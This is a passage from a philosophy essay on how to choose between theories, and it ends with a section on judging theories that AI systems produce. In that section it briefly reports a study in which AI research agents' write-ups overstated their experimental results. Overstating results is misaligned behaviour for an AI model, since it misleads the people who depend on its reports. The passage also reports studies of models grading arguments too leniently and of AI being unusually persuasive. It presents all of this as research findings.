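Lange's other argument appeals to past discoveries. Moving a magnet near a wire produces the same current as moving the wire near the magnet. Physicists explained the two cases differently until Einstein gave a single explanation in 1905. In mathematics, Leibniz noticed by 1695 that the formula for raising a sum to a power looks just like the formula for differentiating a product several times, and mathematicians later found the common reason. Each such discovery gives us a little more reason to expect a common explanation the next time we find a striking similarity. This record is more useful to philosophers than the general success of science, because it includes mathematics, where explanations aren't causal.

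### Whether the virtues would have misled scientists

In *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, Bueno and Shalkowski (2019) deny that the virtues are signs of truth, even in science. Williamson says that virtues such as simplicity and strength are intrinsic, so we can recognise them by examining the theory alone. But whether a theory is true depends on the world, so Bueno and Shalkowski ask why its intrinsic features should make it more likely to be true. If we have to examine the world to find out whether a theory is virtuous, they argue, the virtues can't help us choose between theories that fit the world equally well.

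The example of the ten verdicts suggests that an intrinsic feature of a theory can be a sign of truth when combined with evidence. We can tell that a theory is rigid just by reading it, and if the evidence then fits, we have more reason to believe it than to believe a flexible rival. But this doesn't help us choose when both theories are equally rigid, or when the evidence was never likely to go against either of them.

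Bueno and Shalkowski also argue that the virtues would have led scientists astray. Their examples are:

- *Ptolemy and Copernicus.* Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, fitted Aristotle's physics. Copernicus had no physics for a moving Earth, so he struggled to explain why a dropped stone lands at your feet. He also still needed epicycles, the small extra circles that Ptolemy had used.
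- *Newton.* His theory had all the virtues but turned out to be false.
- *Quantum mechanics.* It is extremely successful, but it is counterintuitive and conflicts with relativity, and physicists disagree about how to interpret it.
- *Frege.* His theory of arithmetic was simple, unified and powerful, but it implied a contradiction.

Frege's and Newton's theories failed because they didn't fit the evidence, and Williamson requires a theory to fit the evidence as well as having theoretical virtues. Newton's theory was also much closer to the truth than its rivals at the time, and a comparative method can't guarantee more than that. Quantum mechanics may be hard to believe, but a hard-to-believe theory can still be simple in Williamson's sense.

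Copernicus is their best example, but the virtues didn't all favour Ptolemy. Lange mentions Elliott Sober's argument about the outer planets, which are brightest when they are opposite the sun in the sky. If the Earth and those planets all go round the sun, that is when they are closest to us, so Copernicus's model had to predict it. Ptolemy needed an extra assumption to get the same result.

Bueno and Shalkowski make a stronger point when they call Williamson's appeal to what a theory would explain if it were true "an expression of hope". Physicists once tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by positing another planet, Vulcan, closer to the sun. Vulcan would have explained the orbit, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier had reasoned in the same way about Neptune, and he was right. Astronomers found out which planet was real by observation, but metaphysicians usually can't test their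 theories that way.

Simplicity may be a sign of truth in some subjects but not in others. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, thought parsimony was useful in physics but "a very dangerous implement in biology". Dellsén suggests that we can use our background beliefs about a subject to judge how simple its true explanations are likely to be. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton argues that there is no universal principle of parsimony, and that appeals to simplicity stand in for appeals to background facts.

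This would explain why Williamson's detective is right to ignore the Freemasons, since we know a lot about who commits murders. It helps metaphysicians less, because they have few agreed examples of true theories to learn from. Logicians are better off, because they can draw on centuries of successful mathematics.

### Brenner on science and metaphysics

Brenner, in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, agrees with the sceptics that almost nobody has given a good argument for treating simplicity as a sign of truth, even in science. The exception is the trivial case in which one theory just adds a claim to another. But Brenner thinks that people who trust simplicity in science anyway have no good reason to distrust it in metaphysics, because it would be arbitrary to treat the two differently without pointing to a relevant difference.

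Scientists, unlike philosophers, can test their theories, but Brenner argues that tests never leave only one, because infinitely many theories fit any finite set of data. In the 1930s, physicists posited a single unseen particle, the neutrino, to account for energy and spin that seemed to go missing in a kind of radioactive decay. Two particles with half the spin each would have explained the data equally well, as long as they always appeared in pairs. To explain why nobody has found one alone, we could posit a new law of nature, or invisible gremlins who make sure that nobody does. The gremlin theory explains everything we observe, and Brenner says we reject it because it is needlessly complicated.

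Brenner is right to ask for a relevant difference, but Huemer's point about flexibility and McIntyre's about bias both offer one. Brenner's argument works best against people who trust simplicity in science but can't say why. Those who trust it because rigid theories are more exposed to refutation can check whether a philosophical theory has been exposed in this way. The material reading of "if" has been, and the experiment with the conditional about malaria went against it.

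Brenner also discusses Sober's distinction between two versions of Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't posit things needlessly. The razor of silence is the rule that we shouldn't believe in the extra things, and the razor of denial is the rule that we should believe they don't exist. Metaphysicians usually want the razor of denial. Brenner points out that biologists use it too, since they reject the idea that life on Earth has several separate origins rather than merely declining to believe it. Philosophers who find the case for denial too weak can still use the razor of silence and suspend judgement.

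### The best of a bad lot

Even if the virtues are signs of truth, we can only apply them to theories that somebody has thought of. Van Fraassen objected that the theory we choose "may well be the best of a bad lot". If all the available theories are false, inference to the best explanation will lead us to a false one, however well we compare them.

Scientists have sometimes had only false theories to choose from. Dellsén gives the example of heredity. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of how it works, and all three were wrong. Nobody proposed that chromosomes carry hereditary information until the early twentieth century. If Williamson is right that nobody can define knowledge in terms of belief, justification and causation, then epistemologists who tried to do so were also choosing among false theories for decades after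 Gettier.

Theories nobody has thought of can greatly affect how probable the leading theory is. Suppose we give the rigid theory of knowledge a prior probability of 25 per cent, the flexible theory 25 per cent, and unknown theories the remaining 50 per cent. After the ten verdicts, the rigid theory is still 40 times as probable as the flexible one. If the unknown theories gave the verdicts the same low probability as the flexible theory did, the rigid theory is now 93 per cent probable. If they gave the verdicts the same probability as the rigid theory did, it is only 33 per cent. We can't tell which assumption is right, because we don't know what the unknown theories are.

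The philosopher of science Peter Lipton replied that van Fraassen's position is unstable. Van Fraassen allows that scientists may be good at ranking theories. But they rely on background theories to do so, and could hardly rank well if those theories were mostly false. They must have reached the background theories by ranking too, so they must also be good at thinking of true theories.

Dellsén answers that scientists can rank theories sensibly given their beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. Geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move because the physics of the Earth they accepted seemed to rule it out. They accepted his theory when that physics changed. Philosophers are in a weaker position to use Lipton's reply because they agree on fewer background theories.

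Others have suggested that we should infer the best explanation only if it is also good enough. But scientists who accepted false theories presumably thought those theories were good enough too, so the condition doesn't give much protection against error.

### When to believe the best theory

A weaker conclusion is safer. Dellsén discusses a doctor who examines an injured child and has to decide between a pulled muscle and a torn ligament. The symptoms fit a torn ligament better, and children tear ligaments more often than they pull muscles. The doctor can conclude that a torn ligament is more probable than a pulled muscle, but can't tell how probable either is, because there might be a third explanation. This comparison is enough to decide which test to order. Similarly, a philosopher can have good reason to develop a theory without good reason to believe it.

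Sometimes we can believe what the leading theories have in common. According to Dellsén, the best explanation of how life began may be that it started with RNA, but there are several good alternatives, in which it started with PNA, TNA or GNA. These are all nucleic acids, so we can be more confident that life began with some nucleic acid than that it began with RNA. Similarly, classical logic, K3, LP and FDE all let us infer A from "A and B", so we can trust that rule without knowing which logic is correct. This method gives weaker conclusions, and it still fails if all the leading theories share a mistake.

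We sometimes need to believe a particular theory. Governments try to limit carbon emissions because the theory that humans are warming the planet is almost certainly true, not just because it is better than its current rivals. Dellsén thinks abduction can justify such confidence, but only over time. Evidence has to accumulate until it is hard to see how any other theory could explain it all as well, and people have to keep trying and failing to find a better explanation.

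Philosophical theories meet this standard to different degrees. Classical logic has done well in mathematics and science, and its critics have been trying to improve on it for about a century. This supports believing that it holds in those subjects, although the liar paradox leaves more room for doubt about sentences that concern their own truth. The material reading of "if" is much further from meeting the standard, because it still has a serious rival in de Finetti's theory. Necessitism has a simple logic in its favour, but little evidence could count against it and it has had few independent successes. The material reading and necessitism are both worth developing, but someone who develops them can reasonably suspend judgement about whether they are true.

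Suspending judgement is easier in some disputes than in others. People can live without an opinion on whether Wittgenstein's possible child is something, but a logician who suspends judgement about excluded middle still has to decide whether to use it in proofs. The logician can use it without believing that it has no exceptions, relying on it for numbers, where it has worked well, and leaving open whether it holds for the liar sentence.

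## Whether it matters who produced a theory

When philosophers compare theories for fit, simplicity and strength, they look at what the theories say, and don't seem to need to know who wrote them. A theory of knowledge is equally simple and strong whether a famous professor or a first-year student proposes it. This suggests that a theory's virtues belong to its content, so its provenance (how it came about, and who or what produced it) would make no difference to its merit.

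Yet many people trust a theory less when they learn that its author kept adjusting it to fit the known cases. Critics often make this complaint about the definitions of knowledge that followed Gettier's paper. If only a theory's content matters, it is hard to see what is wrong with adjusting it in this way.

### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science who think that a theory's origin is irrelevant usually defend this by distinguishing how someone thought of the theory from what supports it. Hans Reichenbach introduced the standard terms for these in 1938, "context of discovery" and "context of justification". Karl Popper thought that psychologists might ask how a new idea occurs to someone, but that the answer is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*). The chemist August Kekulé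 said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists don't count the dream for or against the theory. Hempel even thought that there could be no rules for inventing hypotheses, because, as Dellsén explains, the right guess may be completely unlike the data.

Bacon and Newton thought that a good method of reaching a conclusion also showed that the conclusion was correct. Newton considered propositions he had derived from observations more secure than ones supported only by their successful consequences. His contemporary Christiaan Huygens thought we had to judge hypotheses by their consequences, and this view became widespread in the nineteenth century. Williamson's method is closer to Huygens's. Newton's view is right about proofs, since a theorem's derivation justifies it. But anyone can check the derivation, and it would be just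 as good if someone else had found it.

### Good inquirers and good theories

Sankey, in *Epistemic Objectivity and the Virtues*, distinguishes the virtues of theories, such as simplicity and strength, from the virtues of scientists, such as honesty and care. Sankey suggests that the two are connected, because scientists must use judgement to apply the theoretical virtues, and good intellectual character can improve that judgement.

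The quality of a theory doesn't always match the character of the person who produced it. Louis Pasteur was right about the germ theory, but the University of Notre Dame's *Unity of Virtues and the Practice of Science* discusses an argument that he was convinced of it mainly by bias, at a time when the evidence wasn't decisive. And if careful, honest people support each of two rival theories, their characters don't help us choose. Ivanova (2014), in *Is There a Place for Epistemic Virtues in Theory Choice?*, argues that we can't use such personal virtues to single out one theory's defender over another's.

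Honesty matters much more when someone reports data than when someone proposes a theory. We can check how simple a theory is by reading it, but we usually can't check whether an experimenter took the reported measurements. Williamson notes that scientists therefore consider the reputation of the team that did an experiment, although some reputations are undeserved.

### Which virtues depend on content alone

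Consistency and strength depend only on a theory's content. Frege's theory of arithmetic was inconsistent before Russell wrote to him, although nobody had noticed. Similarly, a theory can have consequences that its author has not worked out.

Simplicity is more difficult, because it may depend on the language in which we state a theory. Goodman paired his word "grue" (green if we examine it before a certain date, otherwise blue) with "bleen", which swaps the colours. In English, "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "All emeralds are grue", since we have to mention the date to explain "grue". But someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to explain "green": something is green if it is grue and we examine it before the date, or if it is bleen and we don't.

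David Lewis pointed out in 1983 that we can make any theory look simple by a similar trick. We introduce a word, F, that applies to everything if the theory is true and to nothing if it is false. The theory then becomes "Everything is F". Lewis concluded that we should compare theories for simplicity only after stating them in terms of natural properties, the ones that make things genuinely similar, such as mass and charge. Two grue things may have different colours, so being grue isn't a natural property. This answer is reasonable in physics but harder to apply in philosophy, because we may be unable to tell which of two properties is more natural, as Weinberg and Crowley complained about theories of knowledge.

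Goodman thought instead that we should prefer "green" because people have used it in many successful predictions, and have hardly ever used "grue". If he was right, the history that matters is that of a community's words, not of one theory's author. On either view, a theory is equally simple whoever proposes it, even if only some people grew up with words that make it look simple.

Explanatory power may depend on the audience. Van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, whose meaning depends on context. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why Adam, and not Eve?" or "Why the apple, and not some other fruit?" A theory may answer one of these and not the other. Van Fraassen concluded that explanatory power gives us a reason to use a theory, but no extra reason to believe it. Realists about explanation reply that a theory explains something if it correctly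 identifies what caused that thing or what it consists in, whether or not anyone asks. Williamson needs something like the realist view if he wants a theory of knowledge to explain what knowing is. But on either view it doesn't matter who produced the theory, since the same answer to the same question explains just as much whoever gives it.

When we judge a theory's fruitfulness, we have to distinguish what people could do with it from what they have done with it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. The laws had the same consequences throughout, but hardly anyone drew them. What people have done with a theory may therefore depend partly on who proposed it, but what they could do with it doesn't.

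### How two judges can disagree

Who judges the theories matters more than who produced them. If a person's evidence is what they know, people who know different things can be right to rank the same two theories differently.

Suppose one theory predicts that a room is at 20 degrees and its rival predicts 22. The room is at 20 degrees, and two people each look at a thermometer that reads 20, but the second person's thermometer has been stuck there for weeks. Only the first person knows the temperature, so that person's evidence refutes the rival. The second person's evidence includes the reading but not the temperature, so it counts against the rival without refuting it. If the second person also has strong independent reasons to accept the rival, it may still be the better theory on that person's evidence. The theories are the same for both people, who may be unable to tell that their evidence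 differs.

On this account of evidence, if we know how an author arrived at a theory, that is part of our evidence too. We still have to ask whether it is relevant to the theory's truth.

### Theories built to fit the facts

Philosophers have mainly discussed this question in connection with prediction. A theory accommodates a fact if its author designed it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without being designed to. In this sense, a theory can predict something people already know. For example, general relativity predicted the oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had once blamed on Vulcan, provided Einstein didn't use the oddity to construct the theory.

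The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute back to the nineteenth century. The English scientist and philosopher William Whewell thought a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it couldn't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". The economist John Maynard Keynes, who also wrote on probability, called the special value of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people who propose a theory before they have the data usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason gives the theory its extra support.

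Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, show why the question is puzzling by imagining three scientists. One makes a prediction, tests it and finds it correct. Another gets the result first and changes her theory to fit. A third does the same in secret, then announces the result as a prediction and "confirms" it. The third is clearly dishonest, but if only the theory and the data matter, she has lied about something irrelevant.

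Accommodated facts can support a theory. Some philosophers deny this because the theory's author made sure that the facts couldn't refute it, but the philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a counterexample. When we calculate the average of a class's test scores, we construct the hypothesis about the average entirely from the scores, and the scores establish it beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, the verdict about Mary and the Ford can support Harman's principle about false conclusions even if cases like hers led him to it.

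But in other cases we clearly do trust prediction more. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher, someone watches 99 tosses of a coin, records the apparently random results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Someone else predicts the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. The chance of guessing all 99 by luck is about 1 in 634 billion billion billion, so the second person almost certainly has some reliable method. This gives us a reason to bet on heads that the first person's prediction does not.

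The philosopher Marc Lange changes the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Now the two people seem about equally trustworthy on the next toss, because anyone can see the pattern. The second person's success mattered in the original case because it suggested a pattern we had missed. It would also matter less if we knew a vast number of people had been guessing, since one of them might have been lucky. And if we knew the second person had picked the results at random, even 99 successes would give us no reason to trust their next prediction.

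### Fudging and overfitting

Lipton thinks accommodation often looks suspicious because authors are tempted to fudge. For example, some substances get heavier when they burn, although according to the phlogiston theory they lose phlogiston. Some supporters of the theory replied that phlogiston has negative weight, which fits the result but fits badly with everything else people believed about weight. Lipton argues that looking at the theory may not reveal a fudge, because scientists often judge their own repairs too generously. The fact that someone made a repair to fit a result is therefore a warning that the repair may be worse than it looks.

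Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all the data.

We can illustrate the difference with the five measurements from the earlier example of overfitting, 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4. Suppose Penny has only the first four. If she fits them exactly with a cubic curve, it predicts −2 for the fifth, whereas the closest straight line predicts 4.5. So if she tells us only that her theory came close to the true result of 4, we can rule out the cubic. Annie has all five measurements, and her theory fits the fifth nearly or exactly. We can't tell from that whether she drew a sensible line or used a polynomial of degree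 4 that passes through all five points but predicts later ones badly.

If Penny and Annie then show us their theories, we no longer need to know who predicted what, because we can compare the theories' Akaike scores. If they both drew the same line, it is equally good whoever drew it. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that prediction is better evidence only in some situations, depending on what we already know about the theories.

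Douglas and Magnus think that this underestimates prediction, because we can't always tell how many parameters a theory has. Someone could take a complicated polynomial, fix all but one of its coefficients, and present it as a model with a single adjustable parameter. The formula doesn't show whether the fixed coefficients came from an independent theory or from the data. They add that a successful prediction gives some assurance that we have counted the parameters sensibly. In philosophy, where parameters are even harder to count, this assurance should matter even more.

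### What provenance can add

The earlier comparison of a rigid and a flexible theory of knowledge shows how we can assess a theory by its content, without knowing its history. One version of the flexible theory matched all ten verdicts, but we penalised it for belonging to a very flexible family. We did so without asking whether its author chose the settings before or after seeing the verdicts. If we also know everything the author knew in favour of the theory, we seem to have nothing more to learn from the author's history.

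The philosopher Roger White disagreed in 2003. He compared theorists, who aim at the truth more or less reliably, to archers. If an author designed a theory to fit a fact, the design explains the fit, and we learn nothing about how reliably the author aims. If the theory fits a fact it wasn't designed to fit, that suggests the author aims reliably. White thought this difference would still matter to someone who knew the theory and all the evidence for it, because we don't fully know how reliable our ways of weighing evidence are.

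Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects to the idea that prediction is better in itself, because none of the usual accounts of justification makes a theory's support depend on how someone came up with it. I think White's argument is compatible with this, as long as we distinguish having all the evidence from assessing it correctly. A judge who knew exactly how strongly the evidence supported the theory would learn nothing more from how it was produced, but White's point is that real judges never know this exactly.

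Knowing where a theory came from is most useful when part of the evidence is missing. Mayo discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If researchers make 100 such comparisons and there are no real connections, about five will still pass the usual test of statistical significance. Someone who reads only about those five will be badly misled unless they know how many comparisons the researchers made. A philosopher who tries forty definitions and publishes only the one that fits the cases puts readers in a similar position.

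Later successes can also remove the suspicion. Argon had no place in Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table, so chemists added a column after discovering it. This could have been a fudge, but Douglas and Magnus recount that it soon led to successful predictions of neon and other gases. Philosophers can likewise trust an added condition more if it gives the right results in cases that nobody had considered when its author proposed it.

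Dellsén notes that prediction has its own risk. Scientists who already have a theory may be tempted to invent or distort data to fit it, whereas those who get the data first can simply change the theory. Scientists with a theory to protect may also distort data without realising it. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 other French scientists reported seeing its effects, although it doesn't exist. Philosophers seldom have data to falsify, but they can easily persuade themselves that their theory's verdict on a new case is right. So before we give a theory credit for predicting a verdict, we should find out whether people who have never heard of the theory reach the same verdict.

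## Judging theories produced by machines

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can now write philosophical theories and arguments. We can compare these theories for fit with the evidence and for the theoretical virtues, as we compare theories written by people. But we know little about how reliably the models' theories are aimed at the truth, and the models can produce theories faster than people can read them.

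### The case for automating philosophy

In the LessWrong post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, Cleo Nardo (2026) argues that if Williamson is right about philosophy and we can build AI that automates the natural and formal sciences, we can also build AI that automates philosophy. Otherwise philosophy would be an exception among the sciences, which Williamson denies. More specifically, Nardo argues that philosophers and scientists use largely the same methods, so an AI that can use the methods of science should be able to use those of philosophy. Nardo adds that if philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than leaps by a few visionaries, many copies of an AI could work on different parts of a problem at once.

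Nardo contrasts this with the view of Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI and philosophy. Wei Dai wrote in 2023 that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two don't look alike on the surface, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. In a comment on Nardo's post, Wei Dai adds that we have rough formal theories of mathematics and of science but nothing remotely similar for philosophy. Logic and set theory play this role for mathematics. For science, Wei Dai cites Solomonoff induction, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program that predicts observations and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. Nardo thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but isn't confident.

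Williamson has a reasonable answer to the point about formal theories. Solomonoff induction itself trades fit against simplicity, so it looks more like a formal version of abduction than something philosophers don't do. Scientists also made progress for centuries without Solomonoff induction.

Wei Dai has a stronger argument about what machines can learn. Developers can train an AI on huge numbers of mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. They can't do this with theories of knowledge, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check them against. Even if philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, such differences can greatly affect what an AI can do. For example, an AI that can prove theorems in an afternoon would still have to wait a year to observe how a fox population changes over that time.

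### What a proof checker certifies

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month, settling a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To find the permanent, we choose one number from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiply them. We do this in every possible way and add up the results. The theorem implies that as the grid grows, no method can keep the number of additions and multiplications below a fixed power of the grid's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step against a small set of rules.

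Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, or even follow its reasoning. People do have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, but mathematicians agree on the definitions here.

Sider's short proof that everything is necessarily something shows how little proof checking would settle in philosophy. If we wrote the proof in Lean, the program would accept it, because each line follows from the one before by standard rules. Contingentists already know this but reject one of the rules, so a certificate would give them no reason to change their minds. Similarly, a checker could confirm that if Mary has a justified true belief but doesn't know, then knowledge isn't justified true belief, but it couldn't establish whether she knows. And if a philosopher's premises contradict one another, a checker based on classical logic will certify any conclusion from them.

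Still, much philosophical work consists of working out what follows from what, and machines can make that part much more reliable. A program that searched for contradictions might have found the one in Frege's system before Russell did. It could also check Stephanou's derivations of contradictions from claims about truth, or Tennant's claim that a logic without some standard rules is enough for mathematics.

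### What models do when they argue

In August 2026, the philosophy blog Daily Nous reported that the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* had knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Goldstein says in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that the two worked together "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student in some fields". Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The case therefore shows that a model can write publishable philosophy under close supervision, but it is weaker evidence of how a model would do alone.

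In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested models on a task closer to the search for a definition of knowledge. They started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of a model looked for a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. In one version, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Their accuracy, as rated by the model Claude Opus 4.5, rose for two rounds and then levelled off. The researchers told the models not to just list exceptions, but the definitions became more and more like lists.

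Epistemologists took decades to do much the same thing after Gettier. The experiment also suggests why it happened. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples from runs in which Opus played against itself, and on average they considered only 32 per cent valid. If they were right, about two in three repairs addressed a problem that didn't exist, so Opus was fitting its definitions to errors.

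Opus judged 60 per cent of the same counterexamples valid. Everyone accepted its objection to "A game is an activity done for fun", which was that a stressed professional poker player is still playing a game. But Opus also accepted children's make-believe without rules as a game, and four of the five humans didn't. Any two humans agreed on between 57 and 78 per cent of the cases, and Opus agreed with each of them about as often. Opus differed mainly in being too lenient. It accepted the counterexample in 96 of its 108 disagreements with a human. Its leniency also makes the accuracy ratings less trustworthy, since Opus supplied them. Nobody has asked human philosophers to play 50 rounds in a row, so we don't know that they would do better.

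Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, studied how well models grade arguments. They reasoned that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree on whether an objection to it is any good. They collected 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, decision theory and other fields, and experts rated each critique from 0 to 1. One position was a joke proof that we can derive what ought to be from what is:

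1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because the premise only states what someone believes. Three experts scored it 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 scored it 0.9 and called it an excellent critique. A better objection is that the second premise has to include the claim that we ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks we ought to do.

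Most of the models did better than this example suggests. GPT-5 had the lowest average error when ranking critiques of the same position, at 0.080, against 0.173 for random ratings. The measure gives more weight to mistakes where the experts saw a bigger difference between the critiques. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guess that this is because companies train such reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. If so, the result supports Wei Dai's view. But these models are more than a year old, and models that were more capable in general were also better judges, so current models may well do better.

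The team has since enlarged the collection. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a version with 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is now the correlation between its ratings and the experts'. The developers put the highest realistic correlation at about 0.85, where 1 would be perfect, because the experts don't fully agree among themselves. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (August 2026) combined this test with two others into a Conceptual Reasoning Index, for questions that can't easily be settled by experiment.

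Scores on such tests can be too high or too low. In the original collection, critiques by models were mostly weak and long ones by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could do well just by recognising the style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model trained on the experts' ratings that improved mostly at spotting weak critiques, often ones written by models. It kept its advantage when the critiques were reworded, so it wasn't relying only on style. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave twelve leading models low scores at first, then found that much of the problem came from the required answer format and the way the task was framed.

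Studies of AI doing scientific research are also relevant, because there a write-up can be checked against measured results, which philosophers seldom have. Epoch AI reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) that two models, despite thousands of dollars of experiments, failed to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, but their write-ups overstated the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results.

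### How a machine's theory can look better than it is

Models learn from human writing, so they may learn our mistakes. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) discusses models that answer as if they belonged to a particular group, such as physicists, and notes that their outputs reflect the views in their training text. A model's agreement with us about heaps, for example, may not be independent evidence, and asking a thousand models doesn't help if they were all trained on much the same text. But machines needn't share every human heuristic. If two informants each have a reason to guess that a number is even, but their reasons together prove that it is odd, a machine that calculates probabilities correctly won't conclude from their agreement that the number is even.

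Good prose can also make a theory seem to explain more than it does. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For July 2026 (Part 2)* (2026) describes a study in which AI was more persuasive than human experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI lost its advantage when it had to reply at human speed and with messages of human length, which suggests that much of its persuasiveness came from how much it could say and how quickly. Some of what it said may have been good evidence, so we shouldn't distrust an argument just because it persuades us, but we should check whether it still looks good when shortened. For example, Opus defended its verdict on make-believe by citing "developmental psychologists, game theorists, and ordinary usage", which sounds more impressive than the human judges' comments, which tended to be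 brief.

When a model produces many theories and only the highest-scoring one is kept, that theory's score will tend to be too high for purely statistical reasons. Suppose a model writes 1,000 equally good theories, and a grader scores them with independent, normally distributed errors. The top theory is the one with the largest error in its favor. On average, its score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above its true merit, where a standard deviation measures the typical size of an error. With ten theories, the figure is about 1.5, so the size of the overestimate depends on how many theories the model wrote.

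Real theories differ in merit, so choosing the best of many can still be worthwhile. If their true merits vary as much as the grader's errors do, the winner out of 1,000 will on average be 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical theory, and the winner out of ten will be 1.1 better. In each case, the winner's score will on average overstate its advantage by a factor of two. We can correct this by having someone else score the winner again, as long as the new grader's errors are independent of the first one's. If both graders like long, confident answers, they will overrate the same theory.

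### A procedure for testing the theory

We can guard against these mistakes by testing the theory in stages.

1. *Restate it plainly.* Someone other than the machine should write the theory in a few sentences and define any new words. Plantinga's "warrant" shows why the definitions matter. If nobody can produce a short version, the theory may be a list of cases.
2. *Check its deductions.* A proof checker can do this once we have put the premises in formal terms. We also need to make sure that the premises are consistent and that the formal version says the same thing as the English one.
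3. *Test it on cases withheld from the producer.* We fix the theory first, write new cases afterwards, and collect verdicts from people who haven't seen the theory.
4. *Ask for rivals.* We should ask other people and other models for a simpler theory that gives the same verdicts, and for a good theory that gives different ones.
5. *Watch whether others can use it.* People who had no part in producing the theory should be able to apply it to new problems without going back to the machine for the answers.

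The third step is especially useful for catching theories that fit the cases by luck. Suppose 1,000 theories do no better than a coin toss on ten yes-or-no cases. There is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will match all ten verdicts and so look excellent. That theory's chance of matching ten new verdicts is less than one in a thousand.

The cases used to test a machine's theory have to be new, because a model has probably read about Mary's Ford, the fake barns and what philosophers have said about them. In Epoch AI's study, two newer models did better than the first two, but the newer ones already knew about the human method. New cases can't reveal an error that everyone shares, so we still need to look for heuristics behind the verdicts.

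Asking for rival theories helps with the worry that all the available theories are false. Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, suggest that the way human minds work leads scientists to overlook some alternatives that fit the evidence, and that machine learning could find them. They propose using systems that learn from scientific data. A language model trained on philosophy papers is more likely to suggest alternatives that philosophers have already discussed, although these may include some that the theory's defenders have forgotten.

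The procedure is not specific to machines, and philosophers should also use it on one another's theories. It matters more for theories produced by machines because we have less experience of where machines go wrong and no one can read everything they write.

### A theory that nobody understands

A machine's theory might pass the first four tests that we can carry out and still baffle everyone. Physicists have already met this problem. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion 2026) describes how AI designed more than a dozen new gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the best human designs. Krenn and two other physicists could calculate how the designs would perform, but after half a year of analysis they still couldn't see the general idea that made the designs work.

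We can understand and test a theory that an AI has stated clearly without knowing what went on inside the AI. Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, point out that scientists don't have to submit measurements of their brain activity when they submit a theory for publication. A theory is harder to judge when we can't understand its content.

Krenn and Champion use a test of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. By their test, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. Someone who understands the model of Ann and the tree can see, without calculating, that sharper eyesight would let Ann know more about the tree's height. A theory of knowledge that gave the right answer for every case, but only after a million steps of computation,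 wouldn't give us understanding by this test.

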